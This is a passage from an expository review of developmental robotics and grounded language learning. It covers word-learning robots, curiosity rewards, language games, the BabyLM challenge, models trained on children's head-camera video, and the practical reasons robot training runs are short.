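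By the end of the week the robot had stored 924 words. Of these, 632 were nonsense, the result of misheard sounds or speech cut in the wrong place, and 234 were near-duplicates of real words. That left 58 distinct, meaningful words: 40 nouns, 10 adjectives, 4 verbs and 4 function words. The nonsense words did less harm than their number suggests, because they made up only about 10 per cent of the word counts the robot learned from.

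The robot's sorting stopped improving after about 120 lessons. Snacks and cookies came in boxes that looked and felt similar, and it kept merging and separating the two categories. The visual features its designers chose contained no information about colour, so they had unintentionally made it impossible for the robot to learn what words like "blue" mean. When the members of a category happened to share a colour, the robot attached the colour word to the category and then used it for new objects of quite different colours.

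In a smaller experiment, Araki and colleagues had four young men who knew nothing about the robot teach it 20 objects. Two taught a robot that looked at them and tried out words, and the other two taught one that gave no response. The teachers of the responsive robot used longer sentences as its accuracy improved, but shortened them almost to single words when it kept getting an object wrong. Four people are too few to establish the effect, but the result is consistent with long-term recordings of a child and caregivers at home.

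The month-long experiment came from the same laboratory. Nishihara, Aoki and colleagues, in *階層ディリクレ過程を用いたロボットによる概念と言語の長期学習* (roughly, "Long-term learning of concepts and language by robots using hierarchical Dirichlet processes"), made two changes to the method. First, the robot estimated the number of categories from its data and could add new ones. Second, it used its concepts to help recognise speech. For each utterance, the speech recogniser proposed several possible strings of sounds, and another program cut each string into words. The robot then chose the version that best fitted what it was seeing and feeling, and used the chosen words to improve its model of the language. If it was holding a bottle, it would choose a string containing "bottle" over a similar-sounding string that had never gone with bottles. Nakamura and colleagues tested this loop on 50 objects and found that it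 raised speech recognition from 64 to 74 per cent and correct sorting from 80 to 94 per cent.

The lessons again took three to five hours a day. *Online Joint Learning of Object Concepts and Language Model* (2016), an English paper on the experiment, reports a total of over 100 hours with one person and 499 objects, including drinks, toys, keyboards and comic books. At the end, the robot sorted 61.7 per cent of the objects as people did, compared with 38.1 per cent for a version without the loop between concepts and speech. The researchers also tested the robot's state after 449 objects on the last 50, as if they were new. It sorted 86.0 per cent of those correctly, perhaps because they came from only about twenty categories.

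In the longer experiment, after about 140 objects, the robot formed a category that applied to almost everything. The researchers had not seen this in shorter experiments, and a test with 50 objects would have ended before the category appeared. About 75 per cent of the words in it were function words of the kind found in "this is a…", which the teacher used whatever the object. From about that point, the number of the robot's categories grew at the same rate as the number in the human sorting. Nishihara and colleagues suggest that once the robot had a category for what all objects share, it could base new categories on their differences. The robot also became more likely to produce words like "this" when it was unsure what something was, as small children do. The resemblance to children is loose, and the evidence comes from one robot with one teacher.

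Taniguchi and colleagues report that a robot of this type learned about 70 appropriate words from a month of interaction. Nishihara and colleagues give no word count, so the figure may come from a continuation of the one-week experiment. Either way, it is only slightly higher than the 58 words learned in the one-week experiment.

A child who is awake for 12 hours a day gets 100 hours of experience in a little over eight days. By the estimates given earlier, she has been awake for about 3,500 hours when she says her first word and 7,500 when she can say 200, a rate of about 0.03 words per hour. The robot learned 0.7 words per hour, but it had a teacher who presented a new object every twelve minutes on average. It also took its visual features from an existing neural network and its knowledge of speech sounds from a standard recogniser. The child spends much of her first year acquiring the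 equivalent visual and speech knowledge, while also learning to sit, reach and crawl.

### Curiosity as a reward

In the long experiments, a person chose the objects. Children choose much of what they explore, and to do the same, a robot needs a measure of what is worth exploring. It could seek surprise, measured as the error in its predictions, but it may then spend all its time watching television static, which it can never predict.

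Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner proposed a better measure in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (2007). They reward the robot for learning progress, the fall in its prediction error:

LP(t) = ē(t − τ) − ē(t)

Here ē is the average error over a recent run of attempts and τ is the interval over which the robot compares. Suppose its error stays at 0.01 when predicting a blank wall and at 0.9 for static, but has fallen from 0.6 to 0.4 for what happens when it hits a toy. The progress is 0, 0 and 0.2, so the robot keeps hitting the toy. Once it can predict the toy well, progress drops to zero and it moves on. The robot divides its experience into regions of similar situations and tracks progress in each one, because otherwise switching from a hard activity to an easy one would look like learning.

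Oudeyer and colleagues tried this with AIBO, Sony's robot dog, on a baby's play mat with a toy to bite, a toy to hit, and a second robot that responded to AIBO's sounds. Nobody gave AIBO a task. It started with unfocused movement, then concentrated on one kind of action at a time, and later directed actions at the objects they worked on. This order came from the reward and from what was on the mat, not from a schedule set by the designers. It is a simple case of developmental learning, although biting a toy is far from having a concept of it.

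A study from October 2025 combines curiosity with language, though it uses another measure. Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, reward a robot for information gain,

D(q ‖ p)

where p is its estimate of the hidden state of things before an observation, q is its estimate afterwards, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the two differ. If a look at a block raises the probability that it is red rather than blue from 50 to 90 per cent, the gain is 0.53 bits. If the look changes nothing, the gain is zero. The robot also earns rewards for carrying out commands and for varying its movements. Meanwhile, the part of the system that predicts sensations learns to make the same divergence smaller. The robot thus looks for experiences that change its estimates, and training on them makes them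 less informative.

The robot exists only in simulation. It resembles a small truck with a crane, and has a camera of 16 by 16 pixels and 16 touch sensors. In each trial it faces two objects and receives a command that combines one of six verbs, one of six colours and one of five shapes, for instance to touch the top of the yellow pillar. It has 30 time steps to succeed. Whenever it achieves any possible goal, even the wrong one, a tutor's voice names what it has just done. The robots trained on 60 of the 180 possible commands, and Tinker and colleagues tested them on the other 120.

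After 60,000 training trials, robots trained with a curiosity reward succeeded on 85.1 per cent of the commands they had never practised. Robots without the reward managed 41 per cent, but reached 80.8 per cent after twice as much training. The reward therefore sped up learning but wasn't necessary for it. The difference in speed would matter a great deal on a real machine. If each step took one second, 60,000 trials of up to 30 steps would take up to 500 hours, and training without the reward would add up to 500 more.

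The robots learned the practised commands first and only later managed new combinations, much as young children use a verb in a few fixed phrases before they use it freely. With a smaller vocabulary of four verbs, four colours and three shapes, and again a third of the commands used for training, success on new commands fell to 29 per cent. Tinker and colleagues conclude that a richer vocabulary helps a learner generalise. The experiment doesn't fully support this, because the number of training commands also fell, from 60 to 16. Each verb appeared in about ten training commands with the larger vocabulary and four with the smaller one, so the extra practice with each word may explain part of the difference.

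In another experiment, the researchers swapped the meanings of two commands, so that "watch magenta pillar" required the robot to go near the green pole, and vice versa. Nine out of ten robots had some success at first, then got worse as they applied the general rule, and finally did better than they had at first. Children do something similar when they say "went", then "goed", then "went" again. Final success on the swapped commands averaged only 51 per cent and ranged from 5 to 90 per cent across robots.

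### Stacking blocks with learned categories

Developmental learning requires later abilities to build on earlier ones. In *Bottom-up learning of object categories, action effects and logical rules* (2015), Emre Ugur and Justus Piater demonstrated this with a robot that learned to build towers. The robot first acted on single objects, recorded what changed, and grouped the objects by how they responded. In related work, Ugur and colleagues accepted a grouping of effects only if the robot could predict the group from the object's features and the action. This excluded distinctions the robot couldn't use.

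In the second stage, the robot put objects on top of each other. It predicted the outcome using the category labels from the first stage as well as raw measurements of both objects. Taniguchi and colleagues report that the labels clearly made it easier to learn what could be stacked. The robot then converted its categories and effects into the form that planning software needs, in which every action has conditions that must hold beforehand and effects that follow. *Skill Learning by Autonomous Robotic Playing using Active Learning and Creativity* (2017) describes how the planner used them to work out sequences of actions for building high towers, but criticizes such systems for needing elaborate machinery to define the conditions and effects.

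Reuse also helps a robot learn large concepts. "Build a tower" is useful in a plan but very hard to learn directly. A robot can first learn small concepts such as "bend a finger", which are easy to learn from experience but of little use in a plan, and then combine them into larger ones.

*DeepSym* (2020), a successor, uses a neural network to form the categories and extracts rules that a person can read. One rule gives a probability of 0.959 that the upper object will stay on top if it rolls in all directions and the lower object can be pushed, can have things inserted into it and is no larger than the upper one. If each placement is independent, a plan with three such placements will work 88 per cent of the time (0.959³), and one with ten only 66 per cent. *Joint Discovery of Object and Action Symbols through Effect Prediction* (2026) extends the approach to finding categories of actions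 and objects together. The "symbols" in this literature are categories in the sense used here, because they are internal to one robot and not shared by a community.

### Language games

Luc Steels, a Belgian AI researcher, approached symbols from the social side. In his Talking Heads experiments, which began in the late 1990s, software agents looked through pairs of movable cameras at coloured shapes on a board and had to invent a shared vocabulary. They did so by playing a guessing game over and over:

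1. The speaker picks a shape and finds a category that separates it from the others in view, such as being red or being on the left.
2. It says its word for that category, or makes one up if it has none.
3. The hearer guesses which shape the speaker means.
4. If the guess is right, both agents raise the score of that word and lower the scores of its rivals. If it is wrong, the speaker indicates the shape, and the hearer adopts the word or adjusts its meaning.

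Suppose half of a group of agents says "wabo" for red and half says "limi". If by chance "wabo" succeeds a little more often, its scores rise, agents use it more, and it succeeds more often still, until "limi" disappears. No agent can see the group's whole vocabulary or decide what it will be. This is a simple working version of the loop between individual communication and shared symbols that Taniguchi and colleagues describe for human communities.

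Lopes and Chauhan (2008), in *Open-ended category learning for language acquisition*, call this horizontal transmission, because the agents create the language among themselves. Children mostly learn language vertically, from people who already speak it. Steels and Kaplan also tried vertical transmission, with an AIBO whose human teacher pointed at objects and named them. The robot learned three names: "Poo-Chi" (another robot dog), "Red Ball" and "Smiley". They stress that learners need social interaction to direct their attention to what they should learn. Baldwin's experiment with infants and adults' gaze also suggests this.

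Learning more names proved difficult. Lopes and Chauhan found that systems of this kind usually stopped at no more than 12 categories. Their own agent learned 68 from a person who clicked on an object in the camera's view, named it, later asked the agent for its name, and corrected mistakes. However, the agent had no body for handling objects, and the person had already chosen the categories. The number of categories therefore doesn't measure how much of the work the learner did, as a comparison with the robot that shook and squeezed things shows.

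*Multiagent Multimodal Categorization for Symbol Emergence* (2021) combines the two approaches. Several agents each form categories from their own senses and develop shared signs, so a sign from one agent can help another infer something it has not sensed.

Steels has said that the symbol grounding problem, the question of how signs inside a machine come to be about things in the world, "has been solved". Taniguchi and colleagues reply that it is still hard to build a robot that learns language bottom-up and begins to talk with people. They can both be right, since machines in the language games did connect signs they had invented with things they saw, and agree on them, without a designer supplying the meanings. But the games don't show that this process extends to the vocabulary of a small child, let alone to grammar.

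### The Toddler Barrier

Stefik and Price (2023), in *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs*, observe that developmental robotics projects have typically stopped before the level of a child of about two, who does not yet speak fluently. They call this the Toddler Barrier. In their example, a toddler is building a tower of blocks when his father comes to a closet with his arms full of presents, and the boy gets up and opens the door. Ugur and Piater's robot could do something like the stacking. To help as the boy did, a robot would have to recognise that the man has a goal, that he will probably drop the presents if he frees a hand, and that it could help.

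By their account, the next abilities to develop would be intrinsic motivation, imitation, imagination, coordination and communication. The study by Tinker and colleagues made progress on some of these. Its robots are curious. After seeing only the first moment of a trial, a fully trained robot could predict the rest well enough to carry out its command, which is a limited sort of imagination. The robots also combine verbs, colours and shapes in ways they never practised, which goes beyond what the earlier word-learning robots did. But they respond to only 17 words or phrases and can't speak, while an average two-year-old says about 200 words. Only the tutor communicates, so the robot cannot ask for help or an explanation. Tinker and colleagues point out that their model has no earlier stage of learning without language, and that it lacks the joint attention, imitation and adjustment to the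 learner that caregivers provide.

Neither that study nor the 2026 work on object and action categories takes a robot past the barrier, and the survey *Physical AI* (2026) found that exploration, retention and social teaching had mostly been demonstrated separately and briefly. The observation still holds for robots that learn from their own activity and social contact, but it has never applied to AI as a whole. Stefik and Price describe a second obstacle for developmental systems, the Reading Barrier. A machine past this barrier could use what people have written skilfully and sceptically. Large language models read and write far better than any toddler, and they learned to do so by training on text, without first acquiring the abilities of a two-year-old.

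## Whether human-like concepts require a long development

Stefik and Price (2023) compared large language models, despite their fluency, to pedantic children who know books but lack experience. They argued that a robust AI should start with a few innate abilities and extend them by acting in the world and learning from people. *The Construction of Reality in an AI* (Johnston, 2023) traces the same idea through fifty years of programs modelled on Piaget's theory. One of them, by Gary Drescher, stored knowledge in units of context, action and result, such as seeing the hand in one place, moving it backward and seeing it in another. It then built larger units from these.

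In premises, the argument behind such work runs as follows:

1. People build their concepts cumulatively, from what they experience through their bodies.
2. The order and duration of that experience shape the concepts, over and above the amount of data in it.
3. A short training run on data collected in advance cannot have the same effect.
4. So a machine without a long development lacks human-like concepts.

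Even if short training can't imitate the way people learn, a machine might reach similar concepts by another route, much as one person learns a city by walking and another from maps. The conclusion therefore follows only if no other route leads to the same result. One could guarantee this by defining human-like concepts as those acquired in the human way, but then the conclusion would have no bearing on what the machine can do. It would be better to test whether a machine can use concepts as people do, to sort things, infer what it hasn't observed and apply words.

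### Whether concepts need a body

Stevan Harnad gave the best-known argument for linking symbols to the senses in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He compared a program that manipulates symbols purely by their shapes to the dictionary reader mentioned earlier, who understands none of the words. The program's symbols mean something only to its users. He proposed that a system first learn from its senses to recognize some categories, such as horses and stripes, and attach names to them. It could then learn from words alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes.

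Grounding a vocabulary takes less direct experience than one might expect. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2016), Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and colleagues treated dictionaries as networks of definitions and calculated that about 1 per cent of the words could define all the others. In principle, a learner who had grounded those words could learn the rest by reading.

People born blind can learn a lot about colour through language. In *Shared Understanding of Color Among Sighted and Blind Adults*, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow, but reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both groups thought that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to share a colour than two cars, and they made similar inferences about invented objects. A usable concept of colour therefore doesn't require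 seeing colour. However, the blind participants had their other senses and a lifetime of conversation, so the study doesn't test whether concepts can develop without a body.

Language models trained only on text come closer to such a test. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Sensory Judgments Across Six Modalities* (2024), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues asked several GPT models to rate the similarity of pairs of colours, sounds and tastes described in text. The models' ratings correlated with people's, and the researchers could reconstruct the colour wheel from the models' ratings. Writers can see and hear, so their texts contain much information about what things look and sound like. The correlation doesn't show whether the symbols mean anything to the system itself, which was Harnad's question, but it is evidence against the practical worry that a model without senses would get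 the relations between sensory qualities wrong.

The body may matter more for some concepts than for others. In *Large Language Models Without Grounding Recover Non-Sensorimotor but Not Sensorimotor Features of Human Concepts* (2025), Xu, Peng and colleagues compared human and model ratings of about 4,400 words. The ratings agreed best on features unrelated to the senses or movement, less well on sensory features, and hardly at all on motor features, such as how much an action involves the hand or foot. Models also trained on images came closer to human ratings on visual features. These models are now several generations old, and the gap may have narrowed.

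Newer models often learn from images as well as text, so they no longer fit Harnad's description of a system that has only symbols. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested several on matching pictures with words and sentences, where guessing gives 50 per cent. Google's Gemma 4 scored 92.1 per cent on nouns and adjectives and 75.5 per cent on grammar. Such models handle pictures from the web better than a wearer's view of the world. Lin and colleagues cite a test using cameras worn by people going about their day, on which such models answered only 24 to 52 per cent of questions correctly.

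The premise about bodies is therefore a reasonable description of how people usually get their concepts, as long as it allows for what they learn from words. It is too strong as a condition for having concepts at all, though it may hold for the parts of a concept that concern movement.

### Whether order matters

The classic evidence that a network can benefit from learning in a childlike order is Jeffrey Elman's *Learning and Development in Neural Networks: The Importance of Starting Small* (1993). Elman trained a small network to predict the next word of sentences in an artificial language with relative clauses. In a sentence like "the boys who chase the dog run", the network has to make the last verb agree with "boys", not the nearer "dog".

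Elman's network failed when it saw the full mixture of sentences from the start, but succeeded when he began with simple sentences and gradually raised the share of complex ones. It also succeeded on the full mixture when he cleared its memory every three or four words at first and less often later. A small child's short memory might help her in the same way, by hiding complicated relations between distant words until she has learned the simple ones.

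Rohde and Plaut (1999) disagreed in *Language Acquisition in the Absence of Explicit Negative Evidence*. They trained similar networks and found that starting small was unnecessary, and that it was harmful when they made the language more like English by restricting which nouns could go with which verbs. A network of this kind tends to learn short-range patterns first anyway, so there is no need to hide the long-range ones. Rohde and Plaut suspected that Elman's network had failed because its initial weights were too close to zero.

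The BabyLM challenges have since tested the effect of training order on real language at a much larger scale. In this yearly contest, which began in 2023, teams train language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. By the estimates given earlier, a child hears 10 million words in one to three years, and 100 million is more than a six-year-old has heard. The organisers' dataset includes speech to children, conversations, film subtitles and children's stories.

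In curriculum learning, a model gets its data in a planned order, usually from easy to hard. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), 13 teams (41.9 per cent) tried this in the first round, and most saw no consistent improvement. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that it was again the most popular approach two years later, but that the best entries had instead changed the network's design or its training objective.

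One reason may be that the speech children hear doesn't get harder as the method assumes. *Do Syntactic Categories Help in Developmentally Motivated Curriculum Learning for Language Models?* examined CHILDES, a large collection of conversations with children, and found no strong differences in syntax between age groups. Some training orders did help with reading tasks. *The BabyLM Challenge*, an article in The Transmitter by a participant in the 2024 round, is also more favourable and says that borrowing from patterns of human language learning can help.

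Wilcox (2025) concludes from the contest's first round that models can learn robust linguistic generalisations from a human-sized dataset, though not yet by mechanisms that are plausible for people. Repetition of the data was one implausible feature. In the 2024 round, models that used more computation tended to do better, and some made many passes over their data. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, explain that the contest now normally allows about ten passes, because children don't hear every sentence hundreds of times.

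Adding pictures or a teacher model hasn't helped much so far. Choshen and colleagues say that no entry trained on images and text beat the organisers' baselines, and that no entry taught by another model beat the best text-only ones. A study in the *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop* confirms that models trained on images tend to do worse on grammar tests. These results are weak evidence about children, since captioned photographs from the web are a poor substitute for handling a cup while somebody talks about it.

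There is better evidence that a bad start can do lasting harm. As described earlier, people born with cataracts had trouble with faces years after surgery. Similarly, in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2019) trained networks on blurred images before switching to sharp ones. If the blur lasted too long, the network stayed less accurate even after long training on sharp images. So the order of experience can shape what a learner ends up learning, but this doesn't show that a child's order is the best one or that a machine needs it.

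### What a child's recordings can teach a network

If growing up contributes something that the data don't, a network trained on a child's own sights and sounds should learn less than the child does. Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, tested this with recordings from a head-mounted camera that one child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They used 61 hours of video, about 1 per cent of the child's waking time, with 37,500 transcribed utterances.

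Their model has two parts. One turns a video frame into a list of numbers v, and the other turns an utterance into a list u of the same length. Training makes the lists more alike when frame and utterance come from the same moment, and less alike otherwise. For frame i, the loss is

−log [ exp(vᵢ·uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(vᵢ·uⱼ/τ) ]

where vᵢ·uᵢ measures how similar the frame is to its own utterance, j runs over all the utterances in the batch, and τ is a constant such as 0.07. Suppose a frame with a ball in it has a similarity of 0.3 to "roll the ball" and 0.1 to each of two other utterances. The fraction is 0.90 and the loss 0.11. If all three similarities were equal, the fraction would be one third and the loss 1.10. Nobody tells the model which word belongs to which object. It associates "ball" with balls because, over many moments, they keep turning up together.

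In the test, the model got a word and had to choose the matching picture from four. On 22 categories from the child's surroundings it was right 61.6 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 25 per cent. When the researchers paired frames and utterances at random before training, accuracy fell to 26.7 per cent. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images with text from the web, scored 66.7 per cent on the same test. The child-trained model did worse on objects photographed against a white background, scoring 34.7 per cent on 64 categories where CLIP scored 99.4 per cent. It also confused hands with sand, because the adults had mostly mentioned hands when the child was playing in sand.

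The model never touched anything, and it saw the frames repeatedly in shuffled order. It still learned what many words refer to, which counts against the claim that collected data can't produce human-like concepts. However, choosing a picture is a modest test of a concept, and it doesn't show whether the model would expect a ball to roll. The child also shaped the recordings, as Vong and colleagues acknowledge, because the camera pointed wherever the child chose to look, and adults often talked about what the child was doing.

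Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning through a child's egocentric input*, repeated the experiment with about 500 hours from three children, training a separate model for each child. On 41 categories the best models scored 51, 49 and 43 per cent. The child whose model scored lowest had parents who often talked to each other about things out of view. For the first child, they also compared models trained on different amounts of automatically transcribed speech. About three and a half times as much data raised accuracy on the original test only from 56.9 to 63.2 per cent. Given CLIP's score, the test may leave little room for improvement.

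Lin and colleagues got much worse results from more data. They trained two kinds of model on 863 hours of video from cameras worn by infants and young children. The models scored 53.6 and 50.5 per cent on the test used for Gemma 4, barely better than guessing. The same designs reached 66.5 and 61.9 per cent when trained on a similar amount of data consisting of captioned pictures. To test whether the match between words and pictures made the difference, Lin and colleagues shuffled some of the captions. With three quarters of them shuffled, the better design still scored 61.2 per cent. Parents' speech evidently matches what the child is seeing even less closely than those shuffled captions matched the pictures.

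This doesn't contradict the earlier experiments, because the new test is harder. It includes grammar and rare words, while Vong and colleagues tested common things from one child's surroundings. But the result shows how little these methods learn from the kind of experience that teaches children to talk. Lin and colleagues suggest that models need to use gaze and pointing, connect words with actions and their effects, and keep track of what people are talking about over longer periods. A learner that interacts with people could get much of this even without a long development. Building in some structure also helps a little. In *Objects Before Words*, Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026) gave a model a bias towards treating scenes as made of objects, and it scored 2.6 percentage points higher than the 2024 model on a 15-category version of that model's test.

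All of these models could go over their data repeatedly. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers objected in 2025 that such repetition makes the results irrelevant to children. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) responded in *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* by training a model on one pass through a single child's recordings, in chronological order. A simple version scored 27.5 per cent on the original test, close to guessing, while shuffled and repeated training gave 57.3 per cent. Their own system, which divides the recordings into events of about three minutes and replays stored examples during training, scored 43.4 per cent. However, it stored up to 60 per cent of the recordings, so it only partly answers Bowers's objection.

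| Training | Recordings | Test | Accuracy (chance) | Distance covered from chance to perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vong and colleagues, shuffled | 61 hours, one child | 22 familiar categories | 61.6% (25%) | 49% |
| Same model | Same | 64 categories, white background | 34.7% (25%) | 13% |
| Vong and Lake, shuffled | About 500 hours, three children | 41 familiar categories | 43–51% (25%) | 24–35% |
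| Jiang and colleagues, in order with replay | 221 hours, one child | 22 familiar categories | 43.4% (25%) | 25% |
| Lin and colleagues, shuffled | 863 hours, many children | Words and grammar | 50.5–53.6% (50%) | 1–7% |

So a child's order of experience is an obstacle for this sort of network, but it isn't always one. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Sheybani and colleagues in which the order of infants' experience helped a network learn to see. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026), order made little difference. The model sees one video frame and a tenth of the next, and predicts the rest of the second frame. To do this well, it must learn what moves together. The researchers can then simulate moving one small patch of a cup and identify the cup as the parts that the model predicts will move with it.

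After training on 132 hours from one child, the model could track motion, judge which of two points was farther away, separate objects and predict what happens when a hand pushes something. It did about as well after a single pass through the data in order of the child's age as after shuffled training. Its abilities emerged at different times without planned stages, with depth early and the separation of objects late. It learned no words, and the researchers built in the procedures for reading out each answer, so it has only part of what a concept requires.

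### Necessary, efficient or needed to keep up

Of the argument's four steps, the description of how people form concepts holds with the amendment about words. The claim that order can matter also holds, though there is little evidence that duration does. The claim that collected data can't substitute for development is too strong, since models trained on the web's images and text already do much of what we use concepts for. The conclusion depends on that claim, so the argument doesn't establish it. People may still reasonably believe that development matters, because "requires a long development" can mean that development is necessary for having concepts, is an efficient way to get them, or is needed to keep them current.

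Human-like concepts may still require a long development if they are closely tied to movement. A weaker claim is also hard to dismiss: the long development may be necessary in the people who supply the data rather than in the learner. The models got their human-like concepts from text and pictures made by people who had all grown up slowly, and even the 132 hours of video came from 21 months of a child's life. AlphaZero, which learned chess without human games, formed some concepts that grandmasters then had to learn from it.

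There is a stronger case that a long development makes learning efficient. If a child got a new pairing of sight and speech every five seconds while awake, she would have had 5.4 million by her second birthday, compared with CLIP's 400 million pairs of images and text. But this doesn't show that the length of her childhood makes her efficient. The word-learning robots, which had a patient teacher and ready-made senses, learned more words per hour than a child does, and the video-prediction model learned a lot from 132 hours because of how its designers set up the task. None of these experiments gave learners the same amount of experience over different lengths of time. Until one does, interaction and built-in structure explain the child's efficiency at least as well as duration does.

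Keeping concepts current depends on what happens after they have formed. Communities change what their words mean and name new things. A model trained on text up to the end of 2020 would have learned "Omicron" as a Greek letter but not as a coronavirus variant. It would need some way to learn the new meaning, but not a long development. A robot that developed for ten years would go out of date just as quickly as a model trained in three months if both then stopped learning.

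## Why most machine learning happens in short runs

A robot that learns for ten years is still hypothetical. One of the largest robot training runs of 2026 used 96 robots and lasted less than eight hours. Runs are short because of how neural networks learn, how difficult and expensive robots are to work with, and how researchers test them.

### Why one life makes poor training data

Standard training relies on shuffled data, but in a single life each moment closely resembles the one before. Suppose that neighbouring observations have a correlation of ρ, and that the correlation shrinks by the same factor with every further step. For estimating an average, such as the average gradient, n observations are then worth only about

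n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

independent ones. A camera that takes 30 frames a second takes 18,000 in ten minutes. If ρ is 0.99, they are worth about 90. Working for longer doesn't help much if the work is monotonous. In an example from *Physical AI*, a robot that holds one pose may do so successfully while learning almost nothing about how the motion of one joint affects the others.

A learner's data also change as it improves. A robot that gets better at grasping sees fewer failed grasps, but software that estimates how good an action is needs examples of both success and failure. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) therefore describes trying to keep the two roughly equal. A robot that learned only from its latest attempts would lose that balance as it improved.

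Researchers usually get round both problems by storing experience first and shuffling it afterwards. Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018), in *QT-Opt*, trained robot arms to pick objects out of a bin. Seven arms made 580,000 attempts over four months, in about 800 hours of robot time. Training sampled at random from a single store of all the attempts, whichever robot or experiment they came from. The arms began with a crude hand-written program that succeeded in 15 to 30 per cent of attempts, and switched to the learned policy once it succeeded half the time. The method could use all these attempts because it is off-policy, meaning that it can learn from attempts by other programs or by its own earlier versions. An on-policy method can use only attempts by the latest version, so it needs new ones after every update, and may need millions of actions in total.

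Once the data are stored, training is a computing job with a definite end, and nobody needs to keep the robots running. Training on the stored attempts alone gave a success rate of 87 per cent on new objects. The robots then made another 28,000 grasps in a brief final stage while training continued, which raised the rate to 96 per cent.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning while Deploying* that a dataset collected beforehand can't fully cover the new objects, layouts and requests that robots keep meeting in homes and shops. A network that then trained only on the new experience would risk forgetting what it learned earlier.

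### The cost of each attempt

In reinforcement learning, a learner usually tries a task, ends the attempt and starts again from much the same place. This reset takes one command in a simulator, but in the real world somebody has to return the robot and its surroundings to a starting state. *MT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues, 2021) automated the job with motorised bins that shuffled the objects and tipped them back after an attempt. Each attempt took about 25 seconds, including the reset, and seven arms made nearly 800,000 of them over sixteen months. A person spending ten seconds on each reset would have needed about 2,200 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. The bins saved this labour but limited the robots to tasks that fit in a bin. People still had to label about 5,000 images per task so that software could recognise success.

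Many methods speed up a robot's learning by having a person correct it or take over when it gets into trouble. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, call the result a "human bottleneck". Supervisors get tired, react late and cost money, which limits how long a run can last and how many robots it can include.

Robots also break, run out of power and get into positions they can't recover from. According to *Continual Learning* (2020), these difficulties explain why so few continual learning experiments use robots. Billard, Albu-Schaeffer and colleagues note in *Which AI for robotics?* (2025) that for some tasks, trial and error would destroy too many machines, and that with flying robots it could endanger people.

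Nobody can speed up a physical run, but a simulator can run much faster than real time and in many copies at once. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* describes a grasping policy that trained in simulation and then on only 5,000 real grasps. It succeeded 91 per cent of the time, a result that had previously taken more than 500,000 real grasps. However, simulators can still model contact forces and soft materials inaccurately, as Billard and colleagues explain, so a skill that works in simulation may fail on the robot.

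Physical runs also can't be repeated exactly. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) plan to compare four ways of scheduling a robot's practice, with 20 ten-minute sessions for each. They will randomise the order of the sessions because motors heat up, the light changes and parts wear. Over ten years, such changes would make it hard to tell whether a robot's behaviour had changed because of learning or because its body had aged.

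### Learning without resets

Learning often fails without resets. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that standard methods without resets have failed to learn difficult tasks. Resets give a learner regular practice from positions where success is possible. Without them, a robot that has pushed an object into a corner may spend hours failing to get it out.

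In reset-free learning, the robot restores its own starting conditions. The simplest version has one policy for doing a task and another for undoing it. Gupta, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Reset-Free Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Task Learning*, extended this to a set of tasks that reset one another. Their robot had to turn a three-pronged object to a given angle in the palm of its hand, and it often dropped the object. Training repeated these steps:

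1. Check where the object is and look up the matching task in a task graph, a set of rules that the designers wrote. If the object is off to one side of the table, the task is to move it to the centre. If it is in the centre, the task is to pick it up. Once it is in the hand, the task is to flip it into the palm or turn it.
2. Run that task's policy for a fixed number of steps, training it on its own stored attempts.
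3. Go back to step 1.

Whenever the robot dropped the object, it practised picking it up. At first it spent most of its time moving the object to the centre, but it reached the later tasks more often as it improved. After about 60 hours without human intervention, it could turn the object correctly about 70 per cent of the time. With the same method, it learned in about 25 hours to insert a pipe into a fitting on the wall, and succeeded over 60 per cent of the time.

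The method removed the need for a person to pick up the object, unless it fell off the table. The designers still chose the tasks, wrote the graph and defined a reward for each task. A motion-capture system tracked the object, and the arm followed a script when picking things up. Gupta and colleagues had also designed the hand to work for 100 hours or more without breaking. Judged by the three conditions of Meinert and colleagues, the robot updated as it went and had no resets, but because of the graph it didn't have to work out where one task ended and the next began.

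Another machine can sometimes do the resetting. In *Robot Trains Robot* (2025), a robot arm holds up a small humanoid as it learns to walk on a treadmill. If the humanoid tilts too far or pulls too hard on the arm, the system counts this as a fall and the arm lifts it upright for another try. This saves human effort but requires a second robot.

Telrandhe and Sharma found that a robot arm succeeded less often when it practised without a person resetting the scene. Their small arm used one policy to put a cube into a tray and another to take it out. The first policy succeeded in all 10 attempts when a person placed the cube by hand, but in only 28 of 47 in the continuous loop. In an early version of the loop it failed every time, because each attempt began wherever the arm had last stopped, while all its training demonstrations began at a fixed home position. They solved this by sending the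 arm home between attempts, so their reset-free practice still required resetting the robot itself.

In 51 minutes of robot time, failed attempts took up 27 per cent of the working time under one scheduling rule and 36 per cent under another. People had to help when the arm knocked the cube out of reach. Earlier methods for deciding what to practise had treated every attempt as costing the same. Telrandhe and Sharma propose choosing attempts by their value after costs:

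G − (λ₁t + λ₂d + λ₃h)

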